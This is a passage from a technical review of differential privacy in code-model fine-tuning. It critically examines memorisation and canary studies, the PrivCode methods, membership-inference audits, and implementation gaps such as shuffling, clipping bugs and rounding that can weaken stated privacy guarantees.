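Licences were the most memorised type with and without differential privacy, although that finding comes from about 21 passages. Catal and colleagues write that the benefit did not vary significantly between types, which is hard to reconcile with falls of 20% and 100%. The fall for control flow may be small because most of those matches were fuzzy, and a capable model can write a loop very similar to one in the training data without having memorised it.

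Passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to be memorised, even after deduplication. Simple, repetitive passages were also more likely to be memorised.

These tests do not measure membership inference. A model that cannot reproduce a passage may still give it a noticeably higher probability than similar unseen code, so the small difference between the results at ε = 10 and ε = 0.1 is no reason to think the two settings protect membership equally well.

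### What the Zurich models could still do

Catal and colleagues tested code quality on HumanEval and on 45 problems of their own. They found no significant difference in pass rates between private and ordinary fine-tuning at any ε and concluded that differential privacy preserves the models' abilities and can even improve them.

The statistical test was too weak to support much confidence in that. With six models, it can detect a significant loss only if all six get worse. If five lost ten points and the sixth gained one, the difference would not be significant. Each of the 45 problems is also worth 2.2 percentage points, so a change of a few points may come from one or two problems.

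The 45 problems came from the training data, so they test what a model retained more than how well it handles new code. HumanEval's short, general exercises, by contrast, have little to do with the 25 repositories, and a model that learned almost nothing from fine-tuning would keep its original score.

Perplexity on the held-out files is a better measure of what the models learned about this code. It rose in all six models at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1 (p = 0.031), an increase the researchers call slight. Private training also took more time and energy, but the differences were not significant.

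### How many records contain one line of code

The Zurich study uses 1,024-token windows with a "stride" of 256, which affects how many windows contain a given line. Programmers use "stride" in two ways, and the paper does not specify which one applies.

- *If 256 is the step,* a new window starts every 256 tokens. A token in the middle of a long file is then in four windows, and a line that crosses a boundary touches five.
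- *If 256 is the overlap,* a new window starts every 768 tokens. Two-thirds of the tokens are then in one window and one-third are in two.

Under the first reading, group privacy for four records raises ε from 1 to 4 and multiplies δ by about 31. It raises ε from 10 to 40, which is too high for a useful guarantee. But it raises ε from 0.1 to only 0.4, which still limits an attacker's advantage to about 0.2, plus a small amount for δ. The strictest of the three settings, ε = 0.1, therefore gives a line of code real protection under either reading, as long as the line has no copies elsewhere.

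### PrivCode: training on artificial code

The noise in DP-SGD does more damage to some training runs than to others, and Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PrivCode*, try to confine it to a small model. (This is a different team from the one that studied near-duplicate families.) Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune a "junior" model with 1.5 billion parameters on private code, using DP-SGD.
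2. The junior model writes new code for about 55,000 public prompts, such as "write a function that validates an email address".
3. A program runs each result and discards code that fails. A much larger public model then describes the surviving code in words, and the program discards anything whose description doesn't match the prompt. About 28% of the code passes both checks.
4. They fine-tune a "premium" model of about 7 billion parameters on what is left, without noise.

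Only the first step uses private code. The later steps process its result, so the premium model has the same guarantee as the junior one. In the main experiment, the guarantee was ε = 3.97 with δ = 0.00001, for 19,551 snippets and 100 training steps. Each record is one code snippet, and the researchers treat its prompt as public.

The first step also includes an extra loss term to guard against broken syntax. This term keeps the junior model's predictions for structural tokens, such as `for` and `def`, close to those of the model before fine-tuning. The structural tokens come from the private snippets, so the term involves private data, although Liu, Gong and colleagues argue that it does not. The proof still holds because the term depends on one snippet at a time and its gradient goes through the same clipping and noise as the rest.

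The next table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of four premium models, solved on the first attempt. MBPP and BigCodeBench are two more sets of programming problems.

| Fine-tuning method | HumanEval, from an instruction | HumanEval, completing code | MBPP, from an instruction | BigCodeBench, completing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 80.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% | 46.1% |
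| DP-SGD on the large model | 59.8% | 36.0% | 58.7% | 26.7% |
| PrivCode | 66.5% | 43.9% | 78.3% | 27.9% |

PrivCode did better than applying DP-SGD to the large model directly, and on MBPP it also beat training without privacy. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because the scores of both private methods had a standard deviation of 4.3 points when the researchers repeated the first HumanEval test with other random seeds. PrivCode's whole procedure took about 4.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for direct DP-SGD.

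These scores don't show how much the premium model learned from the private code, because the filters and the public prompts could improve a model by themselves. The researchers could have tested this by running the same procedure with a junior model that had never seen the private data, but none of their comparisons does this.

Tests in other programming languages suggest that private fine-tuning can make a model worse at coding. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model solved 44.5% of Java problems and 47.0% of Rust problems. Direct DP-SGD lowered these scores to 25.0% and 22.0%. PrivCode raised the Java score to 57.3%, but its Rust score of 44.5% was slightly below the original model's.

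### Secrets planted a hundred times

To test for leakage, Liu, Gong and colleagues planted *canaries*, which are invented secrets that appear nowhere else in the data. They wrote five records, each containing one secret (an email address, a name, an IP address, a password or a username). They added each record 5, 10 or 100 times to a dataset of about 12,000 snippets and checked whether the finished models produced the secrets.

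| Copies of each canary | Secrets leaked without noise | Secrets leaked at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% |
| 100 | 75% | 0% |

The figures are averages over the four premium models. Since there were only five secrets, one secret leaking from one model accounts for five percentage points.

The proof doesn't account for the zero in the last row. With 100 copies of the secret, group privacy raises ε from 4 to 400, and a model could reveal the secret every time and still satisfy that guarantee. Liu, Gong and colleagues correctly point out that differential privacy holds however the parts of a program within one record depend on each other, but their argument does not extend to copies in separate records.

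The zeros are still encouraging for a developer who overlooks some copies, since they suggest that the model doesn't readily reveal secrets. But the test detects a secret only if the model writes it in full in response to a related prompt. An attacker checking whether a particular password was in the training data would instead compare the probability the model gives to that password with the probabilities it gives to similar ones. The paper reports no membership attack of this kind.

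### PrivCode++: hiding the prompts as well

PrivCode's privacy guarantee does not cover prompts, which it feeds directly to the junior model. Prompts can be as sensitive as the code. An employee might paste an error message containing a customer's name or describe an unannounced product.

*PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong et al., 2026) therefore counts a prompt and its code together as one record. The system can no longer use the original prompts to request new code, so it learns a substitute. During private training, a small network called an encoder condenses each snippet into a list of 768 numbers. Another small network turns the list into eight artificial tokens, which replace the prompt, and the junior model learns to write the snippet from them. Afterwards, the system draws random lists of numbers, and the junior model writes code for each. A public model then writes a matching prompt for each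 result. Finally, the system filters the results and trains the premium model as before.

The researchers planted secrets as canaries in the code, in the prompts or in both. At ε = 4, the original PrivCode leaked none of the secrets that were only in the code. When the secrets were also in the prompts and had 100 copies, three of the PrivCode models leaked one of the five secrets and the fourth leaked two. PrivCode++ leaked none in any test.

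However, PrivCode++ leaked little even without noise. When the researchers switched the noise off and planted each canary 100 times, no secret leaked in six of the twelve combinations of model and canary type. The random lists rarely cause the junior model to reproduce a particular record, and the premium model never sees the private data. This protection is useful in practice, but it means that zero leakage at ε = 4 is weak evidence that the noise prevents leakage.

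### A membership attack with scores below chance

Liu, Gong and colleagues also ran a membership attack on two of the premium models, using the loss on each record as the score.

| Fine-tuning method | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 69.9% and 59.8% | 49.0% and 59.1% |
| PrivCode | 12.5% and 13.1% | 0% and 0% |
| PrivCode++ | 2.6% and 3.7% | 0% and 0% |

In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the second is for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Both private methods made this attack much less successful. The researchers describe PrivCode++'s scores as near random and the best of the three.

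Random guessing would identify 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%. PrivCode++'s 2.6% is well below that, so members were much less likely than non-members to have a very low loss. As with the perplexity attack on StarCoder, the two groups probably differed in some way unrelated to training. The paper does not describe how the groups were matched or how large they were. PrivCode's 12.5% is therefore not clearly worse than PrivCode++'s 2.6%, and the difference between the groups could have hidden some leakage from both models.

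### A gap in the privacy calculation for PrivCode++

The stated guarantee for PrivCode++ is again ε = 3.97 with δ = 0.00001, now for 400 steps. It depends on an assumption that one part of the training may violate.

PrivCode++ also condenses each prompt into numbers, so that it can train the encoder's numbers for a snippet to reflect what the snippet is for. It uses a *contrastive loss*, which is lower when a snippet's numbers resemble those of its own prompt more than those of other prompts. Developers usually take these other prompts from the same batch. If PrivCode++ does the same, the gradient for one record depends on the prompts of all the other records in the batch.

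DP-SGD's proof requires that removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. With an average batch of 256, removing one record would take away its own gradient and could also alter the other 255. Each clipped gradient has length at most C, so an altered gradient can differ from the original by up to 2C if the two point in opposite directions. In the worst case the sum could change by 511C, while the accountant's calculation used a limit of C.

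The real change is probably far smaller, and the problem disappears if the other prompts come from a fixed public list. The researchers do not say where these prompts come from, and their privacy analysis treats every gradient as the contribution of a single record. Until someone settles this point, the ε of 3.97 for PrivCode++ needs either a further argument or a change to the loss.

### What protecting the prompts costs

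PrivCode++ protects more than PrivCode, yet it did better on some benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it solved 68.3% of HumanEval problems from an instruction, compared with 66.5% for PrivCode, and 43.3% of BigCodeBench completion problems, compared with 27.9%. On MBPP from an instruction, it solved 68.0%, compared with 78.3% for PrivCode. With DeepSeek-Coder, it solved 41.5% of HumanEval problems from an instruction, compared with 56.1% for PrivCode. Liu, Gong and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied artificial code.

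They also tested whether the private data contributed anything by replacing the junior model with Llama 3.1 70B, a public model that had not trained on that data. The score for completing HumanEval problems fell from 64.0% to 31.1%. But they gave Llama only the name of a programming language to start from. A stronger baseline would have been the junior model before it was fine-tuned on the private data, given ordinary public prompts.

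### The four studies compared

| | Grigorenko and colleagues | Catal and colleagues | *PrivCode* | *PrivCode++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 80,000 records of internal Kotlin code | About 2.1 million tokens of public Python code | 19,551 snippets from a public dataset | 19,551 prompts with code from the same dataset |
| Unit of privacy | One training example, up to 8,192 tokens | One window, up to 1,024 tokens | One code snippet | One prompt with its code |
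| ε | About 30 | 0.1, 1 and 10 | 3.97 | 3.97, if the contrastive loss is safe |
| δ | Not stated | 1 / number of records | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Sampling | Not stated | Independent | Independent, according to the algorithm | Random, method not stated |
| Treatment of copies | Not stated | Exact and near-copies removed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Privacy test | Membership attack, type not stated | Extraction | Canaries | Canaries and a loss-based membership attack |
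| Result with privacy | AUC 0.606 (0.901 without) | Large fall in memorisation | No canary leaked | No canary leaked; attack below chance |
| Quality with privacy | ChrF++ 74.8 (75.3 without) | Similar pass rates, higher perplexity | HumanEval 66.5% (80.5% without) | HumanEval 68.3% (80.5% without) |

The HumanEval figures are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B working from instructions, and both comparisons use the non-private score from the first PrivCode paper.

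The study with the smallest ε in the table did not test membership inference. Of the two that did, one used an ε of 30 and the other used an ε whose proof has an unresolved gap. None of these studies tested whether an attacker could detect a family of similar functions. The canary experiments come closest, because the canaries had up to 100 exact copies, but they tested for the secret text itself.

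The choice of data also limits what a company can conclude. Only JetBrains used actual private code. PrivCode and PrivCode++ used short exercises that a language model wrote from public code. These exercises are self-contained and clearly described, whereas a company's files depend on one another and often have no description.

### Models that judge code

All four studies trained code generators, so their results are a poor guide to how DP-SGD would affect a vulnerability detector. A generator that learns little from noisy fine-tuning can still write working code, because it learned to do so during pretraining on public code. A detector's classification head usually starts with random weights, so the detector has to learn the difference between vulnerable and safe functions from the noisy gradients. If it fails, its accuracy will be no better than guessing.

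The noise added by DP-SGD would probably hurt the detection of rare vulnerabilities most. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one function, so a detector may miss a vulnerability type that appears in only three or four training examples, even if it recognises common ones well. Extra copies of a function with a rare vulnerability would make the vulnerability easier to learn, but would also weaken the function's privacy guarantee.

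## Audits of private fine-tuning

A privacy audit attacks a training program to test its stated guarantee. The ε computed by the privacy accountant is an upper limit on leakage, but only if the program does what the proof assumes. The audit measures a lower limit, and if that is above the stated ε, the program leaks more than its developer believes.

### From error rates to a lower limit on epsilon

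In the classic audit, the auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then counts how often an attack is right. The counts are partly luck. If an attack makes no false positives in twenty runs, a false-positive rate of 0 would imply an infinite ε, although the next run might produce an error. The auditor therefore uses the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate that could plausibly have produced the counts. The usual way to find them is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is then

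ε ≥ ln((lowest plausible TPR − δ) / highest plausible FPR).

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a variant of DP-SGD whose developers stated ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 for a handwritten-digit classifier. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified the image as a member if a model's loss on it was below 2.64.

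| | Models trained with the image | Models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack answers "member" | 4,922 | 174 |
| Cautious value per 100,000 | at least 4,491 | at most 274 |

The lower limit on ε is ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274), or just over 2.79. The intervals are wide enough to fail less than once in ten billion audits. If ε had really been 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives would have produced at most about 216 true positives on average.

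Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold by testing several options on other models, which they then discarded. Including those models in the results would have made the attack look stronger than it was, because it had been chosen for performing best on them.

An audit like this can prove that a privacy guarantee is violated, but not that it holds. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even if their image had not exposed the error, the guarantee could still have failed for a different image.

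The number of runs also limits what an audit can detect. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that never makes a mistake shows only that ε is at least 5.6, at 95% confidence. An auditor counting errors this way would need about 40 trillion models of each kind to refute a stated ε of 30, as in the JetBrains study.

### Auditing with one training run

Few developers can afford to fine-tune a large language model even a hundred times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the many runs with many records in one run:

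1. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 test records and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the included test records and the ordinary data.
3. The auditor scores every test record, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess for the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

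If training is ε-differentially private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the earlier guesses revealed. The number of correct guesses therefore can't tend to be higher than the number of heads from the same number of flips of a coin with that bias, apart from a small correction for δ. The proof depends on a separate coin flip for each record, which lets the auditor vary hundreds of records at once without relying on group privacy.

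Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. The point estimate of ε is then ln(90/10), or about 2.2, and the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 1.6. Even if all 100 guesses were right, the lower limit would be only about 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues measured a lower limit of 1.8 on an image classifier with a proven ε of 4. Their audit was *white-box*, meaning the auditor sees every intermediate step of training. A *black-box* auditor sees only the finished model, or only its outputs.

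Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (*Let's Ask Gauss*, 2026) extract more information from a single run by keeping each test record's score instead of reducing it to a yes or no. They fit one bell curve to the scores of included records and another to those of excluded records, then calculate ε from the overlap. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, they measured about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 for the 2023 method. The higher figure depends on extra assumptions, including that each test record contributes a gradient of full length C whenever it is in a batch. They ensured this by inserting artificial gradients, which no real code snippet would produce.

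### Planted canaries in language models

Auditors of language models usually plant canaries, and the choice of canary can determine the audit's result. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 model to generate unusual emails by sampling words more randomly than normal. They planted these in the Enron emails, fine-tuned the model with LoRA, and scored each canary by how much fine-tuning raised its probability. They compared 3,000 planted canaries with 3,000 similar ones they had left out.

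One test with DP-SGD shows how an audit can miss a problem. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with a noise multiplier of only 0.004. Even if a record took part in just five steps, μ would be about 572, and a μ of 5 already gives almost no protection. Yet the measured μ stayed below 1.35 when the planted canaries were random tokens, real emails, invented personal details or pairs of rare tokens. Only canaries generated by the model itself gave a higher value. An auditor who used only the other types would have seen moderate leakage at most, even though the run had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

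The best canary also depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning memorised random tokens easily, but LoRA at low ranks mainly memorised text close to what the model would have written anyway. Plausible but unusual functions would probably make better canaries than random strings for a code model fine-tuned with LoRA. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimised canary images to be as detectable as possible, but their advantage over ordinary canaries became inconsistent at ε = 1, where the noise hid most of the signal.

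Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text. They fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 emails written by the first and looked for traces of the canaries in it. Without differential privacy, they could detect many canaries and reconstruct some, although less easily than from the first model. PrivCode also trains a second model on the first one's output, but its developers only checked whether planted secrets appeared word for word, and Mitchell and colleagues' attack would be a more sensitive test.

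### Canaries with up to fifty copies

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how repetition affects leakage. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, among 75,000 other examples. They then fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA and gave each model the text that came before each secret.

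| Model | Recovered without privacy, 10 copies | Without privacy, 50 copies | DP-SGD at ε = 5, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | near 0% | 61.7% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | not above 6.3% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | above 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | above 90% | 0% |

As with PrivCode's canaries, the differential privacy guarantee does not explain the zeros in the last column, because fifty copies give a group ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. The membership inference attack also did no better than guessing under DP-SGD, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.50.

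Weaker learning may explain some of the zeros, but not all of them. On a test with three possible answers, where guessing scores about 33%, private training lowered VaultGemma's accuracy from 54% to 32% and Llama's from 79% to 47%. Gemma 2 still scored 74%, compared with about 87% without privacy. It revealed no secrets after private training, although it had leaked the most without it. Zero recoveries in a few hundred attempts are also compatible with a true recovery rate of about 1%.

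Noor and colleagues separated the effect of clipping from that of noise, which the studies of code models did not do, and most of the protection came from the noise. Clipping alone reduced Llama's leakage to almost nothing at ten copies, but at fifty copies the model leaked every secret. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the recovery rate at fifty copies from 62% to 83%.

### Shuffled batches

The standard privacy accountant assumes Poisson sampling, but many programs shuffle the records for each pass and split them into equal batches, because random access to a large dataset is slow and training hardware works best with batches of one size. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling.

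Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this matters for one pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 0.000001.

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

With a noise multiplier of 0.5, shuffling gives almost no more protection than processing the records in a fixed order that the attacker knows. In one pass with Poisson sampling, a record has a 37% chance of never entering a batch, whereas shuffling always uses it exactly once. With fixed batch sizes, the attacker can also, in the worst case, rule out batches that don't contain the record, which helps find the one that does.

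The vulnerability detector's ε of about 2.7 depends on Poisson sampling. If the company shuffled its functions instead, it could not publish that figure. Without counting any privacy from shuffling, a safe upper bound is the μ of about 4.5 for an attacker who knows which steps used a function, which corresponds to ε ≈ 31. The true ε may be much lower.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured leakage by training image classifiers many times, rather than calculating the worst case. At a stated ε of 1, they found a true ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which does not exceed the stated value. Across their experiments, the measured ε was up to four times the stated one, though often only with small batches and a strong attacker.

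Some programs shuffle the data only partially, or form batches first and then shuffle their order. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.29 for partial shuffling and 1.00 for shuffling only the batch order. They found such shortcuts in 2.6% of public repositories for ordinary model training. This is a particular risk for code because files from one project often sit next to each other on disk, so forming batches first can put copies within a project in the same batch on every pass.

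A developer can avoid the problem by changing either the sampling or the accounting:

- *Real Poisson sampling.* Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, show that the gap persists over several passes, and describe a practical way to run Poisson sampling on many machines. Mitchell and colleagues used a version with an average batch of 880 and a maximum of 1,024. The maximum is almost five standard deviations above the average, so the program hardly ever has to drop a record.
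- *Fresh batches of fixed size.* Ganesh gives an exact calculation for programs that draw a new random batch of the same size at every step. Adding a record to such a batch pushes another one out, so the sum of gradients can change by 2C instead of C. This is why the method needs about twice as much noise.
- *Random allocation.* Each record goes to randomly chosen steps, independently of the other records. The work on random-allocation DP-SGD cited earlier for its limits on membership advantage covers this method.

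*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling directly and finds that its worst-case results also hold for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors. This is useful in theory, but constant factors matter in practice, since a factor of five would turn an ε of 2 into 10.

### Errors in gradients and noise

The privacy violation that Tramèr and colleagues found came from one misplaced division. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which made each record's gradient 4,096 times smaller before clipping. It then divided by the batch size again when it calculated the sensitivity, so the noise it added was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs. They suggest checking that no batch gradient is longer than the batch size times the stated sensitivity.

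An audit by attack can show that a training program is faulty, but not where the fault is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs the program on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and compares the values that reach each noise-adding step. If those values differ by more than the stated sensitivity, the tool has found the faulty line. It needs no membership attack and takes little enough computation to run whenever a developer changes the software.

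Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations of differential privacy. Most were in tools for statistics or synthetic tables, but one was in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private when neighbouring datasets differ by one record. The researchers say this leak shrinks as the dataset grows and matters mainly for small datasets. They stopped testing each component at the first error, so the count is incomplete.

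Clipping each record correctly is harder in transformers, partly because many use the same weight matrix to read tokens in and to predict them at the end. A record's gradient for that matrix is the sum of two parts, one from each use. If the program measures the parts as though they belonged to separate matrices, it computes a total length of √2 for two parts of length 1, although their sum can have length 2. The clipped gradient can then be up to 1.4 times as long as intended, and μ could be too high by the same factor. LoRA usually avoids this because it leaves the shared matrix frozen.

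Packing several short files into one long sequence can also invalidate a file-level guarantee. If the program clips the gradient of the whole sequence, the guarantee holds for the sequence. If it also joins all the files end to end and cuts the result every 8,192 tokens, removing one file moves every later cut. Two corpora that differ in one file can then produce training sets that differ in thousands of sequences, so the stated ε would not hold for a file. Packing each repository's files separately would confine the change to one repository, but this supports a repository-level guarantee only if the privacy accountant also uses the repository as its unit.

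None of the audits described here measured the effect of shared matrices or packing. Both effects follow from the proof's requirements, and an audit that compares neighbouring datasets, as Cebere and colleagues did, could detect them.

### Rounding

The proof assumes that the noise can take any real value, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Developers often fine-tune language models in bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

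Whether this matters depends on when the program rounds. Rounding after adding precise noise does no harm, because it only processes a result that is already private. If the program rounds the sum of the gradients before adding noise, one record could change the rounding of many coordinates. With batches of 512 and a clipping norm of 0.5, the sum can have a norm of up to 256, so the rounding error can reach a norm of about 1, twice the largest contribution that the proof allows for one record. Real gradients rarely all point the same way, so the usual error would be much smaller. A developer can avoid the problem by adding up the gradients and the noise in 32-bit precision or better.

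Floating-point noise takes only finitely many values. Some exact results may be possible only when a particular record is in the data, so an attacker who sees all the digits could sometimes be certain that the record was included. Cebere and colleagues list floating-point errors like this among the known causes of broken guarantees. They also found that many libraries mishandle infinite and undefined values. Comparing an undefined value with a limit usually returns "false", so a program can fail to clip it.

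None of the audits covered here measured how much bf16 raises the true ε of a fine-tuned transformer. Noor and colleagues trained in bf16 and detected no leakage at ε between 3 and 8, but their attacks used only the models' text and token probabilities, so they could not have detected a difference in the last digits of a weight.

### The cost of choosing settings

Choosing a learning rate, clipping norm or LoRA rank by training on private data also adds to the privacy loss, and the simplest safe approach is to count every run in the total. Suppose the company trains twenty versions of its vulnerability detector, each with μ ≈ 0.59, and releases the best. The combined μ is at most 0.59 × √20, or about 2.6, which raises ε from 2.7 to about 15. This is a worst-case figure, since the company publishes only one of the twenty models. Methods that stop after a random number of trials and release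 only the best result have a smaller privacy loss. Trials on public code add none.

Noor and colleagues tried several configurations before their main experiments and chose among them by performance on validation data. They set the noise to give ε = 5 for a single run. That is reasonable for a study of public data, but a company doing the same with private code would have to count the trials when calculating ε. An audit of the final run alone would also miss information leaked through the trials, so the auditor would have to repeat the whole search with and without the test record.

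### Code that the base model has already seen

The privacy guarantee from fine-tuning does not cover code that the base model memorised in pretraining, and a company's repositories may contain some of that code, such as vendored libraries.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, studied whether overlap with the pretraining data makes fine-tuning data easier to detect. They mainly used Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned it on data from its own pretraining set, on unseen data from the same sources (including GitHub code), and on unfamiliar data such as German Wikipedia articles. They compared LoRA, full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, and prefix tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns extra inputs that steer it.

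The strongest attack tested, RMIA, compares how the model and a reference model respond to the same record. The attacker trained the reference model in the same way, on other records from the same dataset. The next table gives the attack's AUC.

| Fine-tuning method | Familiar sources, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar sources, ε = 8 | GitHub, ε = 8 | GitHub, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
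| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data similar to the pretraining data is at greater risk. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.78 for familiar sources and 0.73 for unfamiliar ones. But most of that difference comes from prefix tuning, and when only the last layer was trained, unfamiliar sources had the higher AUC. Whether the exact text was in the pretraining set made almost no difference. The AUC was 0.76 for books in that set and 0.77 for unseen books from the same source.

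On GitHub code, LoRA leaked least at both values of ε. In a wider search over settings, membership inference on GitHub code had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning at the same perplexity. This is a practical reason for a company to prefer LoRA, although both methods have the same proven guarantee.

A valid guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.525, or 0.55 if the attacker compares datasets in which one record replaces another. On GitHub, LoRA scored 0.52, which is within the limit, but full fine-tuning scored 0.80, slightly more than at ε = 8. The 0.80 could result from chance variation in a small test, a difference between members and non-members, or an error in the training or privacy accounting. Until someone finds the cause, the results at ε = 0.1 are poor evidence of how much the methods leak at small ε.

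The attack was also much weaker when the attacker had no similar data and used the public base model as the reference model. For GitHub at ε = 8, the AUC fell to 0.51 for LoRA and 0.54 for full fine-tuning. An outsider attacking a company's model is usually in this position. An employee, or someone with a leaked part of the repositories, could train a better reference model.

Suppose a company has copied a public library with a known flaw into its products. The base model can probably complete the library's code, so an attacker who looks only at the fine-tuned model's confidence would conclude that every company using that base model has the library. Subtracting the base model's score, as Mitchell and colleagues do, removes most of this error. The remaining difference is evidence about the company's own data, and ε limits that evidence for a single copy of the library, so the guarantee holds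 despite the overlap with public data.

The guarantee does not protect the company's own code if that code was in the pretraining data, for example because an employee once published it by mistake. Noise added during fine-tuning does little to erase what a model has already memorized. Marek and colleagues counted passages that Pythia still reproduced from its pretraining data after private fine-tuning. The number often stayed above 460 with three of the methods, including LoRA, and fell to about 430 with prefix tuning at ε = 0.1.

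### Which gaps are largest

The measured and proven gaps between stated and true ε, in order of their ratio, are as follows.

| Problem | ε according to the accountant | True ε | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise divided by the batch size | 0.21 | above 2.79 | Audit |
| Batches formed before shuffling | 0.1 | at least 1.00 | Audit |
| Shuffling, noise multiplier 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | Proof for the worst case |
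| Shuffling, noise multiplier 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 | Proof for the worst case |
| Shuffling, batches of 100 | 1 | at least 3.46 | Audit |

The attack on deduplication described earlier raised ε from 1 to at least 7.5, which puts it near the middle of this list. An increase from 0.1 to 1 still leaves a useful limit on an attacker, but an increase from 1.96 to 10.99 removes nearly all protection, even though the ratio is smaller. Twenty uncounted trials could matter as much as shuffling, though that estimate is calculated, not measured. The effects of rounding, packing and shared matrices have not been measured. Pretraining overlap changes how much an attack detects without changing the true ε.

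A company should check the scale of the noise and the sampling method first, because both can make a large difference and a developer can check them by reading the program and comparing two short runs.

None of these audits used a code corpus with its naturally occurring copies. Marek and colleagues came closest in their GitHub experiments, but they tested individual records and did not control for copies among them. Noor and colleagues controlled the number of copies exactly, but their secrets were email addresses and phone numbers. The canaries in the PrivCode studies were exact copies planted in short exercises.

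The one-run method could fill this gap if the auditor flipped one coin per near-duplicate family and included or excluded all its members together. This would give a lower bound on ε for the whole family, which should be compared with the group guarantee, not with the accountant's ε for one record. For families of ten or more, the group guarantee is usually too weak for any audit to detect a violation. The audit would still be useful because it would measure how much an attacker can learn about the company's most copied code, and the proof puts almost no limit on that.
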